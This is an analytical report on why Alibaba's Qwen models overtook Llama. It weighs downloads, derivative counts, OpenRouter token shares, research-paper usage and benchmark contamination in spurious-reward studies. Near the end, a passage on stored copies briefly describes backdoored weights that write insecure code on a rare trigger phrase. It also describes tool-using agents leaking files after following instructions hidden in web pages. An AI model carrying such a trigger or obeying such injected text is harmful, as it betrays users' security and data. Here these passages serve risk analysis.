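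The gate also led some people to download copies of Llama, which do not count toward Meta's total. But this cannot explain much of the gap today. The Stochastic Parrot's count for September 2026 credits compressed copies to the original maker, and Meta still had only 4.6% of downloads.

The licence may not have been decisive. Llama took the lead in 2024 under Meta's terms, and Lambert and Brand describe Llama 3's licence as permissive and list it among the reasons for the family's success. Very few companies have more than 700 million users, so the condition on them affected almost nobody directly. Meta also lifted the ban on training other models with Llama's answers when it released Llama 3.1.

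Permissive licences are common among Qwen's less popular rivals. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20B parameters have fairly permissive terms, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, a Chinese news item from August 2026. GPT-OSS and Ai2's Olmo models use Apache 2.0, which is also permissive.

Most Qwen2.5 models were released under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3B model's licence allowed only non-commercial use. By May 2026, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had about half as many downloads as the 1.5B version and two-thirds as many as the 7B version, both of which companies could use freely. The restriction may have deterred some users, but the 3B model still had more downloads than any Llama model below 8B.

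Meta has since tried a permissive licence too, releasing Muse-Glimmer-30B under Apache 2.0 in the autumn of 2026. 凤凰网 reported 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 5.0 million in its first 30 days. By then Qwen had led for more than a year, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the same licence would have affected Llama in 2024.

### Frequent releases

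Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that interest in a model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. It concluded that developers need to update their models often to stay relevant, and credited DeepSeek's run of new models with keeping the company competitive. Alibaba seems to fit this pattern well, as it released three major generations of Qwen between September 2024 and February 2026.

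The six-week figure comes from Choksi and colleagues and refers to how long people kept posting comments and proposed changes on a model's page, not to downloads. They studied 1.12 million models between May 2022 and December 2024 and found such activity for only 94,997 of them. It lasted 43.49 days on average and involved an average of just under two people. The figure therefore mostly describes short exchanges about little-known models.

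People keep downloading popular models long after their release. In AI World's count for 2025, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 had more than 500 million downloads, although Meta had released both in 2024. Three of Qwen's five most downloaded models in May 2026 were from the Qwen2.5 generation, which was then 20 months old. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face found that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, which suggests that launches were not the only source of interest in Qwen.

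Qwen's older models remain popular, so each new generation adds to Qwen's monthly total rather than replacing downloads of earlier models. A developer that publishes many successful models therefore builds up a large and fairly stable base of downloads. Llama had such a base too, but Meta added very little to it after 2024.

Publishing many models does not by itself lead to wide adoption. Mistral kept releasing models, but Lambert and Brand found that its adoption stagnated compared with Qwen's. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other American company, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of these were existing models adapted to the companies' own chips. Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, about as many as Qwen was getting every week by February.

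Developers may not welcome constant updates. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 24% of 1,411 respondents named maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models. A new model can give different answers from the old one, so a company may have to retest its whole product before switching.

### Software support and documentation

Developers have little use for a good model that their software can't run. In a Mozilla survey, people who had stopped using open models were more likely than current users to mention operational problems, but about as likely to mention cost. Among all respondents, 23% complained that deployment was difficult, 18% complained about connecting a model to existing systems, and 17% said the models themselves were not good enough.

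The survey covered open models in general, so it does not show that Qwen was easier to use. But it suggests that Lambert's emphasis on quality is somewhat one-sided, because once several models are good enough for a task, users may choose the one that gives them the least trouble.

Alibaba based the design of the first Qwen models on Llama, so developers of common programs probably had to change little to support Qwen. That would have helped Qwen compete with Llama, but it could hardly have put Qwen ahead, since Llama had the same support first. Gemma and Mistral also work with most of these programs.

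Documentation is more clearly linked to downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 Hugging Face models, compared popular and unpopular ones on 31 features. Documentation features, such as length and number of code examples, separated the two groups most consistently. Given one model from each group, a statistical model using all 31 features could identify the more popular one about 86% of the time.

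This is only a correlation. Well-funded companies can afford both better models and longer instructions, and a model's popularity gives its maker a reason to improve the model's page. The result also compares popular models with obscure ones. Alibaba, Meta and Google all document their main models in detail, so documentation is unlikely to explain the gaps between them.

Software may affect downloads most through its choice of default model, since people who load Qwen by default need not have compared it with other models. Measuring this effect would require comparing the dates when programs changed their defaults with changes in Qwen's daily downloads.

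### Meta after Llama 3

Llama 4 came in two sizes, 109B and 400B, both far too large for an ordinary graphics card. Neither appears in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists for May 2026, so the 109B model's most downloaded version had at most 3.5 million downloads after 13 months, and the 400B model's had at most 3.8 million. Llama-3.1-405B, a model of similar size from the previous generation, had 20.6 million.

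Lambert noted in Interconnects that the older Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western models in late 2025, even though Meta no longer updated or supported them. But Meta had no new small model to attract developers who were starting projects that year.

Llama 4's failure helps explain why Llama stopped growing, but Qwen's growth needs a separate explanation. A successful Llama 4 might have delayed the change of leader, perhaps by many months. Still, to stay level with Qwen through February 2026, Llama would have needed four times the downloads it got in the final six months. Google and Mistral could also have taken advantage of Meta's weakness, but neither gained nearly as much as Alibaba.

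The market was also open to newcomers. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, just as Qwen was passing Llama, and by the end of the year its two models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's. By May 2026, GPT-OSS 20B was the most downloaded model in the 10–50B class. OpenAI's fame surely helped, but the success of GPT-OSS shows that developers would still adopt a good American model that suited their hardware.

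The effect of model size is the easiest to isolate, because DeepSeek OCR allows a comparison within one company. Quality, licensing and Meta's failure are much harder to separate. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 with several small models and put every size under Apache 2.0. That same month, Meta offered only large models and kept its own licence. A developer who moved from Llama to Qwen that spring could get both a newer small model and simpler terms, and download counts do not show which mattered.

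## Derivative models and tokens served as evidence of use

News stories about Qwen's downloads usually treat them as a sign of how much people use it. Rai, for example, called adoption a gauge of which technologies developers choose to build on. Getting from downloads to use takes three assumptions:

1. A model with more downloads is installed on more machines.
2. A model installed on more machines does more work.
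3. A download leads to about as much work for one model as for another, so a model's share of downloads is also its share of use.

Downloads are an unreliable measure of installations, because under Hugging Face's counting rule one machine can add thousands of downloads. Installations are also an imprecise measure of how much work a model does, because people often try a model once and delete it. The least safe assumption is that every download leads to the same amount of work, since a hosting company may download a model once and use it to answer millions of questions.

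Lambert and Brand accept that downloads are not the same as use, but argue that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads and have a similar distribution. They give no correlation coefficient. They do publish how many new models people build on each family and how much text each family processes on OpenRouter, a hosting service. Neither measure has the same flaws as the download counters, so if both gave Qwen a similar lead, repeated downloads could hardly explain all of it.

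### How Lambert and Brand count derivatives

Someone who uploads an altered model to the Hub can name the original on the new model's page. Hugging Face stores this name in a tag of the form base_model:ORG/MODEL. A legal assistant fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B would have the tag base_model:Qwen/Qwen3-8B.

Lambert and Brand count the new models with such tags each month. They include a derivative only if it has had more than five downloads and its base model is on their list of tracked models. As in their download count, they leave out copies that people have merely repackaged for home computers, because these would inflate the totals of small, popular models.

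Automated loading distorts the count of derivative models much less than the count of downloads. A server that loads Qwen3-0.6B 400 times a day uploads nothing, so it adds no derivatives. Making a derivative also takes some effort, since someone has to train or alter the model and then publish the result.

The count still misses many fine-tuned models, because companies usually keep theirs on their own servers and some people who publish theirs don't fill in the tag. It also favours small models, as downloads do. A hobbyist can fine-tune a 1.5B model on one graphics card, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs a cluster of expensive processors. The two measures could therefore agree about Qwen partly because both favour small models.

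### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Mistral led at the start of this period, after reaching 57% in December 2023. Llama then peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. The three families led in the same order as in downloads.

June 2024 is a poor date for the start of Qwen's lead, although Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice of base model as early as that month. They also attribute the month's unusual figures mostly to spam and put Llama ahead for the second half of 2024.

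They do not describe the spam, but a script that uploads thousands of nearly identical fine-tuned models could produce such a spike. The filter might not exclude these models, because loading each one six times is probably enough to pass.

The first half of 2025 is a safer date for Qwen's lead in derivatives. Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025 on, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* also says it had the most derivatives by the middle of that year. Qwen did not pass Llama in cumulative downloads until about September, but cumulative totals include years of old downloads, so their leader changes well after the leader in monthly downloads does. The later date therefore doesn't show that developers built on Qwen before they downloaded it in large numbers.

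The 69% may also overstate Qwen's usual share. Lambert and Brand describe its share between May 2025 and March 2026 as 40% or more and growing slowly, so February's figure was probably well above the average for the period. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which gave people a new model to fine-tune. But even 40% would be about four times the share of Llama or Gemma, which each kept roughly 10% despite few new releases.

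Qwen's lead over Llama is about the same whether measured by downloads or by derivatives. In February 2026, Qwen had 6.3 times as many new derivatives as Llama and about six times as many downloads.

Derivative and download counts agree less well on DeepSeek. Chinese makers together had 70% of new derivatives that month, but those other than Qwen had only about 1% combined, or at most 2% allowing for rounding. Qwen therefore had more than 30 times as many new derivatives as DeepSeek. It had only about 12 times as many downloads, assuming Llama had its usual 25 million that month and DeepSeek had the rest of their combined total. Few derivatives don't necessarily mean little use, because most of DeepSeek's models are too large for casual fine-tuning.

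### Why Alibaba counts 300,000 derivatives

Hugging Face's own totals for Qwen derivatives are larger than anything Lambert and Brand's filter would allow, and Alibaba's is larger still:

| Who counted | Published | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | Qwen derivatives | More than 113,000 |
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | All models with a Qwen tag | More than 200,000 |
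| Hugging Face | August 2026 | Qwen derivatives | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Derivatives, method not given | More than 300,000 |
| Hugging Face | November 2026 | Qwen derivatives | More than 170,000 |

Alibaba gave its figure in the emailed statement that Rai reported. CCPIT cited it alongside the 151,448 derivatives "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that the other half are on sites such as ModelScope. Some of them may be, but a looser definition of "derivative" could explain most of the gap.

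In March, Hugging Face counted about 1.8 times as many models with a Qwen tag as Qwen derivatives. A model can have the tag without naming a Qwen model as its base, for instance if it uses Qwen's internal design. If the ratio was the same in August, the Hub had about 268,000 tagged models, and Alibaba would need only about 32,000 more from elsewhere to reach 300,000. Alibaba has not published a breakdown, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

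Hugging Face's three totals for derivatives are fairly consistent. Constellation Research reported from the August study that 180 to 210 new derivatives were added a day. At that pace, the total would have reached 170,000 around the start of November, which is consistent with the figure 凤凰网 gave from the November report. The March figure is about 10,000 lower than the same pace would predict, so it probably came from data collected around January.

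The August study also counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. By this count, Qwen has more derivatives than Google's and Meta's models combined.

According to 华尔街见闻, the number of public models on the Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. New Qwen derivatives made up only 7% to 8% of that growth. The 69% is a share of a much smaller group, namely derivatives of well-known language models that name their base and pass Lambert and Brand's filter.

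Most derivatives probably have very few users. Across the whole Hub, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads since they appeared. If Qwen derivatives are typical, that is about 130,000 of the 151,448. Some derivatives, such as AMD's conversions of existing models, also took little work to make. The derivative count is good evidence that many developers have worked with Qwen, but weak evidence of how many people use the derivatives.

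Likes on the Hub also point to real interest among developers. 凤凰网 reported that Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise of any model on the site. A person needs an account to like a model and can like it only once, so loading the model repeatedly cannot raise this number.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

Many developers use hosted models and pay by the token. OpenRouter connects these developers to more than 60 suppliers. A developer sends it a request that names a model, and OpenRouter passes the request to a supplier and returns the answer. It charges a fee of about 5.5% on the credits developers buy. By November 2025 it served over four million developers and offered more than 500 models, both open-weight and closed.

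OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* order models by the number of tokens they process, counting both prompts and answers. Token counts measure use much more directly than downloads do, because loading a model without prompting it adds no tokens.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly data on the ten open models with the most tokens. Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

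DeepSeek and Xiaomi accounted for most of the Chinese total in January 2026. DeepSeek led with 31.1%, down from as much as 75.6% the previous June. Xiaomi was second with 27.2%, all of it from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model released in December. All other Chinese makers together had 14.4%, so Qwen had no more than that.

The top-ten limit can undercount a maker with many models. Suppose a company had eight models with 2% of the tokens each, and the tenth model on the list had 3%. The company would have 16% of the tokens, but the data would show zero. Lambert and Brand warn of this problem. It is most likely to affect Qwen, which has hundreds of models. Meta's zero likewise means only that no Llama model made the list.

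The rankings from the autumn of 2026 cover open and closed models together, and none of the leaders named in them is a Qwen model:

| Period | Leading models, in trillions of tokens | What it implies for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Week to 6 September | Tencent's Hy4 preview 14.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 12.9, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash 12.4 | Not in the top ten, so no Qwen model had more than 2.35 |
| 5 to 11 October | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 41, GLM 5.3 Flash 12.2, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash 11.5 | Not in the top five, so no Qwen model had more than 8.28 |
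| Week to 22 November | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 65, its V4.1-Flash 15.4, GLM-5.3-Flash 12.2 | Not in the top four |

The October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the November figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

In the November week, six of the top nine models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111.16 trillion tokens. The top four, all Chinese, processed 102.8 trillion of those, which leaves about 8.4 trillion for the other two. Even if both were Qwen models, they processed only 4% of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled that week. But models outside the top nine processed about 80 trillion tokens, and smaller Qwen models may have handled an unknown part of those.

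Token rankings change much faster than download rankings. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 60% more text in the second week of October than in the week before, and Tencent's Hy4 preview had grown by 379% when it led the ranking in September. A developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one name in a program, so a new release or a free offer can shift much of the traffic within days. Two of the top ten models in early September were free versions, one from MiniMax and one from Nvidia.

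### What OpenRouter leaves out

Qwen's low position on OpenRouter does not prove that people rarely use it, because OpenRouter handles only a small share of the world's AI use. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put it at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Their other figures imply a share of about 0.5%, since they value the market at $35.1 billion for 2025 and their estimates of possible savings imply revenue of about $180 million for OpenRouter.

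The missing 99% is probably quite different. OpenRouter does not see requests that go directly to a maker's own service, to a large cloud company or to a model on the user's own machine. Before it calculates the rankings, it also removes requests that customers want to keep private. Nagle and Yue also exclude fine-tuned models and chatbots sold by subscription.

Several of these gaps matter more for Qwen than for DeepSeek. Qwen's most popular models are small enough for people to run themselves, so users have less need to pay a host. A company that fine-tunes Qwen is likely to run the result privately. Alibaba also sells access to Qwen through its own cloud, including to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to Rai. Hardly anyone has the hardware at home to run a 309B or 671B model, though, so renting by the token is the natural way to use one.

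Downloads and OpenRouter tokens come from largely separate groups of users. Most people who use a model on OpenRouter have never downloaded it, and most who download a model and run it themselves don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

Token counts are also a flawed measure of use. OpenRouter itself cautions that they are not a count of users or requests, or a measure of spending, and that some models are wordier than others. A model that writes three pages of reasoning before a one-line answer generates far more tokens than one that answers immediately. A coding agent may also resend the same long program to the model at every step, so a handful of agents can use more tokens than ten thousand people asking short questions.

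### Open and closed models

OpenRouter's data allows a comparison between open-weight and closed models, which download counts do not. Closed models can't be downloaded, so Qwen could account for every download on the Hub and still be a minor part of AI use.

Nagle, an economist at MIT and the Linux Foundation, and Yue, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected OpenRouter's daily token counts and prices from May to September 2025. They matched the models with their scores on standard tests, and found the following for open models:

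| Measure | Open models |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 20.67% on average, between 15% and 30% from week to week |
| Share of revenue | 4.18% |
| Average price | 15.66% of the closed models' price |
| Score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions | 89.6% of the closed models' score |

Closed models had about 80% of the tokens even though they cost roughly six times as much as open models, and they had 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.70 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter. The highest figure for an open family was DeepSeek's $76,000, so Qwen's was lower.

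Poor performance explains only part of this. In the first half of 2025, an open model took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. In Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate, extrapolated to the whole market, customers would save $24.8 billion a year by moving to open models that were both cheaper and better on the tests. They acknowledge that price and test scores leave out much of what customers care about, such as the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. The $24.8 billion is therefore better read as a measure of how much those other factors matter than as an achievable saving.

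Closed models probably had an even larger share outside OpenRouter. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle says that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to make switching easy. OpenRouter misses private use of open models, which would raise their share, but it also misses the closed models that companies with strict security needs buy directly from their makers.

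In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter's three leading models, two from DeepSeek and one from Z.ai, processed 92.6 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. If their makers have published the weights, as they did for earlier versions, open models had at least 44% of all tokens, more than twice their share in mid-2025. OpenRouter's weekly total had grown 29-fold in a year, from 7.18 trillion tokens, so most of the change came from new traffic rather than from existing customers leaving closed models.

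American models in the top nine accounted for 19.21 trillion tokens that week, compared with 111.16 trillion for the Chinese ones. Similar figures for October cover only OpenRouter, although Chu wrote of them as if they covered AI models worldwide. The totals for the two countries also seem to include only the leading models.

Spending may look quite different. Yicai Global notes that foreign models are still highly competitive where customers pay for valuable work, and that Chinese makers have trouble turning traffic into income. The price gap is large enough for both to be true. 凤凰网 lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50, so the same spending buys about 11 times as many tokens from the Chinese model. There does not seem to be an update of Nagle and Yue's revenue figures to show whether open models still earn as little as they did in 2025.

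### Do downloads and use go together?

Lambert and Brand's claim of a strong correlation can be tested with their own figures. The download column below uses running totals because Lambert and Brand do not publish a full monthly breakdown. The token shares are for open models in OpenRouter's top ten.

| | Downloads up to March 2026 | New derivatives, February 2026 | OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 |
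|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56% | 70% | 72.7% |
| United States | 35% | About 26% | 27% at most |
| Europe | 8% | 4% | Not published |
| Qwen | 46% | 69% | 14% at most |
| Meta | 23% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | About 6% | 2% at most | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi | Not published, but below DeepSeek | 2% at most | 27.2% |

The claim is well supported for regions. China's share is more than half on all three measures, and it took the lead in both downloads and tokens in the summer of 2025. The three measures therefore agree on whether developers have moved from American to Chinese open models.

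For companies, it fails on tokens. By downloads, the order is Qwen, Meta, DeepSeek, Xiaomi. By tokens, it is DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Qwen, Meta, assuming that Qwen had at least one model in the top ten. Every maker has moved by two places. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, can be calculated from the difference in rank, d, for each of the n makers:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (4 × 15) = −0.6

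The negative result from four makers contradicts the statement that the two measures have a similar distribution, at least among the makers that matter most. It is not evidence of a negative correlation in general, because including the many small makers with few downloads and few tokens would raise the coefficient, perhaps well above zero.

China leads in both downloads and tokens served largely because it has both Qwen and DeepSeek. Qwen accounts for four-fifths of the downloads of Chinese models, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi account for four-fifths of the tokens Chinese models serve. If DeepSeek and Xiaomi were American companies, China would still lead in downloads but trail badly in tokens.

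The assumption that each download leads to about the same amount of work is the weakest. At the start of 2026, Qwen had about 5.5 times as many cumulative downloads as DeepSeek but less than half its OpenRouter tokens, so DeepSeek had more than ten times as many tokens per download. Including private use would narrow this gap, because people run small Qwen models on their own machines far more often than DeepSeek's large ones. Nobody counts the tokens those machines process, so it is impossible to say by how much.

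## What reliance on Qwen means for researchers, companies and governments

Download and token counts show that people choose Qwen, but not how hard it would be for them to stop using it. Dependence on Qwen can mean using the model, being unable to replace it, or being exposed to Alibaba, and discussions often confuse the three. A company that has built its whole product around a stored copy of Qwen might need months to replace it, even though Alibaba cannot access that copy. If a company instead rents Qwen from Alibaba's cloud for a minor task, it sends its data to Alibaba but could switch to another model within a day.

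Exposure to Alibaba depends mainly on where the model runs:

| Where Qwen runs | Who can see the data | What Alibaba can do later |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own machines | Only the user | Nothing to the stored copy |
| An independent cloud company | The cloud company | Nothing to the cloud company's copy |
| Alibaba's cloud | Alibaba | Change the model, raise the price or end access |

Customers of Alibaba's cloud do not need to download Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, so the 942.1 million downloads there mostly reflect use that Alibaba cannot see or stop.

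### What can go wrong with a stored copy

A stored copy cannot contact Alibaba, and it would keep working even if Alibaba came under sanctions.

The training may still have left something harmful in the weights. A developer could, for instance, train a model to write code with a security hole whenever a request contains a rare phrase. The model would then pass every test that didn't contain the phrase. Users can check the code it writes, but they can't find the trigger by looking at eight billion parameters, and they don't have the training text to search.

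The software around a model can also leak data. Many companies let their models browse the web, read email or run commands. Any model, whoever made it, can send out confidential files through those tools if it follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

A stored copy also becomes less useful over time. It contains no information about events after its training, and if someone finds a reliable way to manipulate it, the user has to retrain or replace it. A government may forbid its contractors to use Qwen, or a large customer may refuse products that contain it, even though the files still work.

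Some users may have Qwen without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. These copies are harder to find than a piece of equipment, and replacing them can take months.

### Qwen in scientific papers

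Researchers leave better evidence of which models they use than companies do, because they publish their methods. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. Classifiers then separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements about using AI to write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

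Papers that use a single family of models are mostly applied research, while those that use several tend to compare models or study AI itself. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
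| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Qwen accounted for 49.9% of papers that used open-weight models from only one family, close to its share of tracked downloads. Test servers can inflate download counts but not paper counts, so this is good evidence that Qwen's lead is real, at least in research. The classifier that detected model use was right only about 89% of the time, but an error of that size wouldn't eliminate Qwen's lead of more than two to one over Llama.

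But much of the lead comes from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model. For those with no visible link to China, the estimate was 9.2%, about half the 18.5% that used a non-Chinese open-weight model.

### Mathematics scores that rose with random rewards

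When many researchers test their ideas on the same models, they can mistake a quirk of those models for a general finding. In 2025 this happened with Qwen in research on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers.

In the usual version for mathematics, a model answers the same problem several times. A program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Many studies of this method used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it with five kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems:

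| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a model by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin flip favours right and wrong answers equally and so should teach the model nothing about mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. Llama and Olmo models barely improved with such rewards, and some got worse.

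Shao and colleagues then tried two recently published training methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve other model families. A researcher who had tested only Qwen could have reported a gain of 20 points without knowing that rewarding answers at random would have worked as well.

Lambert and several of his colleagues at Ai2, which makes Olmo, were among the 14 authors. They had some incentive to show Qwen's limits, but researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai soon reproduced the main result.

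### Two explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues suspected that the training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code, which it could not run, in about 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

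The habit explains only part of the gain. The figures imply that the model started at about 49% accuracy. If it had switched to code in 90% of its answers, with its code and non-code answers each as accurate as before, it would have reached about 58%. Even if it had used code in every answer, it would have reached only 61%, a gain of 12 points rather than the actual 21.

In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to a safety limit in the training algorithm. The limit normally stops a token's probability from growing by more than a fifth in one update. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 at most. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit has no effect. Updates in random directions could therefore favour what the model already tends to write.

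The Fudan group had a simpler explanation, which was that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% |

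Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, even though the visible text often didn't reveal what the question was. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, it answered 2% correctly. The most likely reason is that the MATH-500 problems and their solutions were on public websites that Alibaba used for training. This could have happened without any intent to cheat, since it is very hard to remove every copy of a well-known test from trillions of tokens of training data.

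Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that leaked test problems were the main cause of the strange gains on MATH-500.

Apart from the leak, this experiment differs from the original in its task and its reward. It used long arithmetic instead of competition mathematics, and the answers had so many decimals that the group replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with one that gave partial credit for near misses. Still, Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on a real competition. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest. On the 2025 contest, whose problems were newer than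 the models, no reward other than one for correct answers raised accuracy by more than 4.5 points.

### Later replies

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged both explanations. The limit on updates took effect for at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and Qwen often improved more when they switched it off. Random rewards also improved QwQ-32B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The researchers argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because more of its randomly rewarded answers are correct.

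The new examples are less independent than they look. QwQ is a Qwen model. The Llama model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and Chen and colleagues write that both R1 and the original Llama show signs of having had MATH-500 in their training data. One of the six authors works at an Alibaba research institute. *Mirage or Method? (2025)*, a study of logic puzzles and other tasks, found that spurious rewards also helped Llama, but only on two tasks.

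In January 2026, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* supported the Fudan group's findings. It located the layers of Qwen2.5-Math that trigger memorised answers. Interfering with those layers lowered scores on the leaked tests but left scores on clean tests unchanged.

The best evidence that leaks are only part of the explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated problems and two copies of Olmo 2 saved partway through its training. One was saved at the end of the main training on web text, the other shortly afterwards, when Ai2 had begun to add more carefully chosen material. They trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy never scored above 14%. The later one started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run.

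That best run is unusual, since the average gain across the same 16 runs was only 4.5 points. But leaked answers can't easily explain even one such run, because the problems were new. The run also shows that random rewards can work on Olmo, at least at certain points in its training. *Checking the Checkers (2026)*, an October review of this research, calls the cause of the effect an open question. Leaks probably explain much of what happened on MATH-500, but some models also seem able to gain from random rewards without leaked answers.

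Researchers who rely on Qwen risk drawing wrong conclusions more than losing access. They can address this with little extra work by repeating the experiment on a second model family and on problems newer than the model. Many already use more than one family. In Dunivin's data, the share of papers that used only one fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in 2026.

### Companies and public bodies that use Qwen

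Airbnb is the best-documented American case. Its customer service agent runs on Qwen, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story of 18 November 2026 in The Jerusalem Post. Airbnb replied that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that the few Chinese models it uses are all open and run only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate.

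If that is accurate, Airbnb uses Qwen without giving Alibaba access to its guests' messages. Airbnb also uses several models, so it can probably replace Qwen, though it would have to test the new model on the same customer requests. The other two companies in the House inquiry were the delivery service DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and stocktaking as the three companies' uses of Chinese models. Anysphere's best-known Chinese base model is Moonshot's Kimi, not Qwen.

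AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trains language models for Southeast Asia. It based earlier versions on Llama and Gemma, and in November 2025 it and Alibaba Cloud announced a version based on Qwen. The programme had invested in Qwen by then, but it has shown that it can change base models. It also has its own collection of Southeast Asian texts, which it can use to train whichever model comes next.

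Apple relies on Alibaba because of Chinese regulation, and would do so even if Alibaba had never published any weights for download. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Apple needed a partner whose models Chinese regulators had approved, and neither Llama nor GPT had that approval.

Many companies refuse to use Qwen. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's view that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because they come from China. These include companies that would run the models on their own machines and whose engineers know the weights send no data back. The companies worry about hidden flaws in generated code and subtle Chinese influence on their systems, which nobody can rule out without the training data.

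Lambert gave no figures and acknowledged a bias towards Olmo, which stood to gain from such refusals. But his point fits the reluctance to use foreign models that Nagle and Yue mention. It means that Qwen's downloads come from a smaller pool of organisations than one would expect from its share, and that this pool may include almost no banks or defence contractors.

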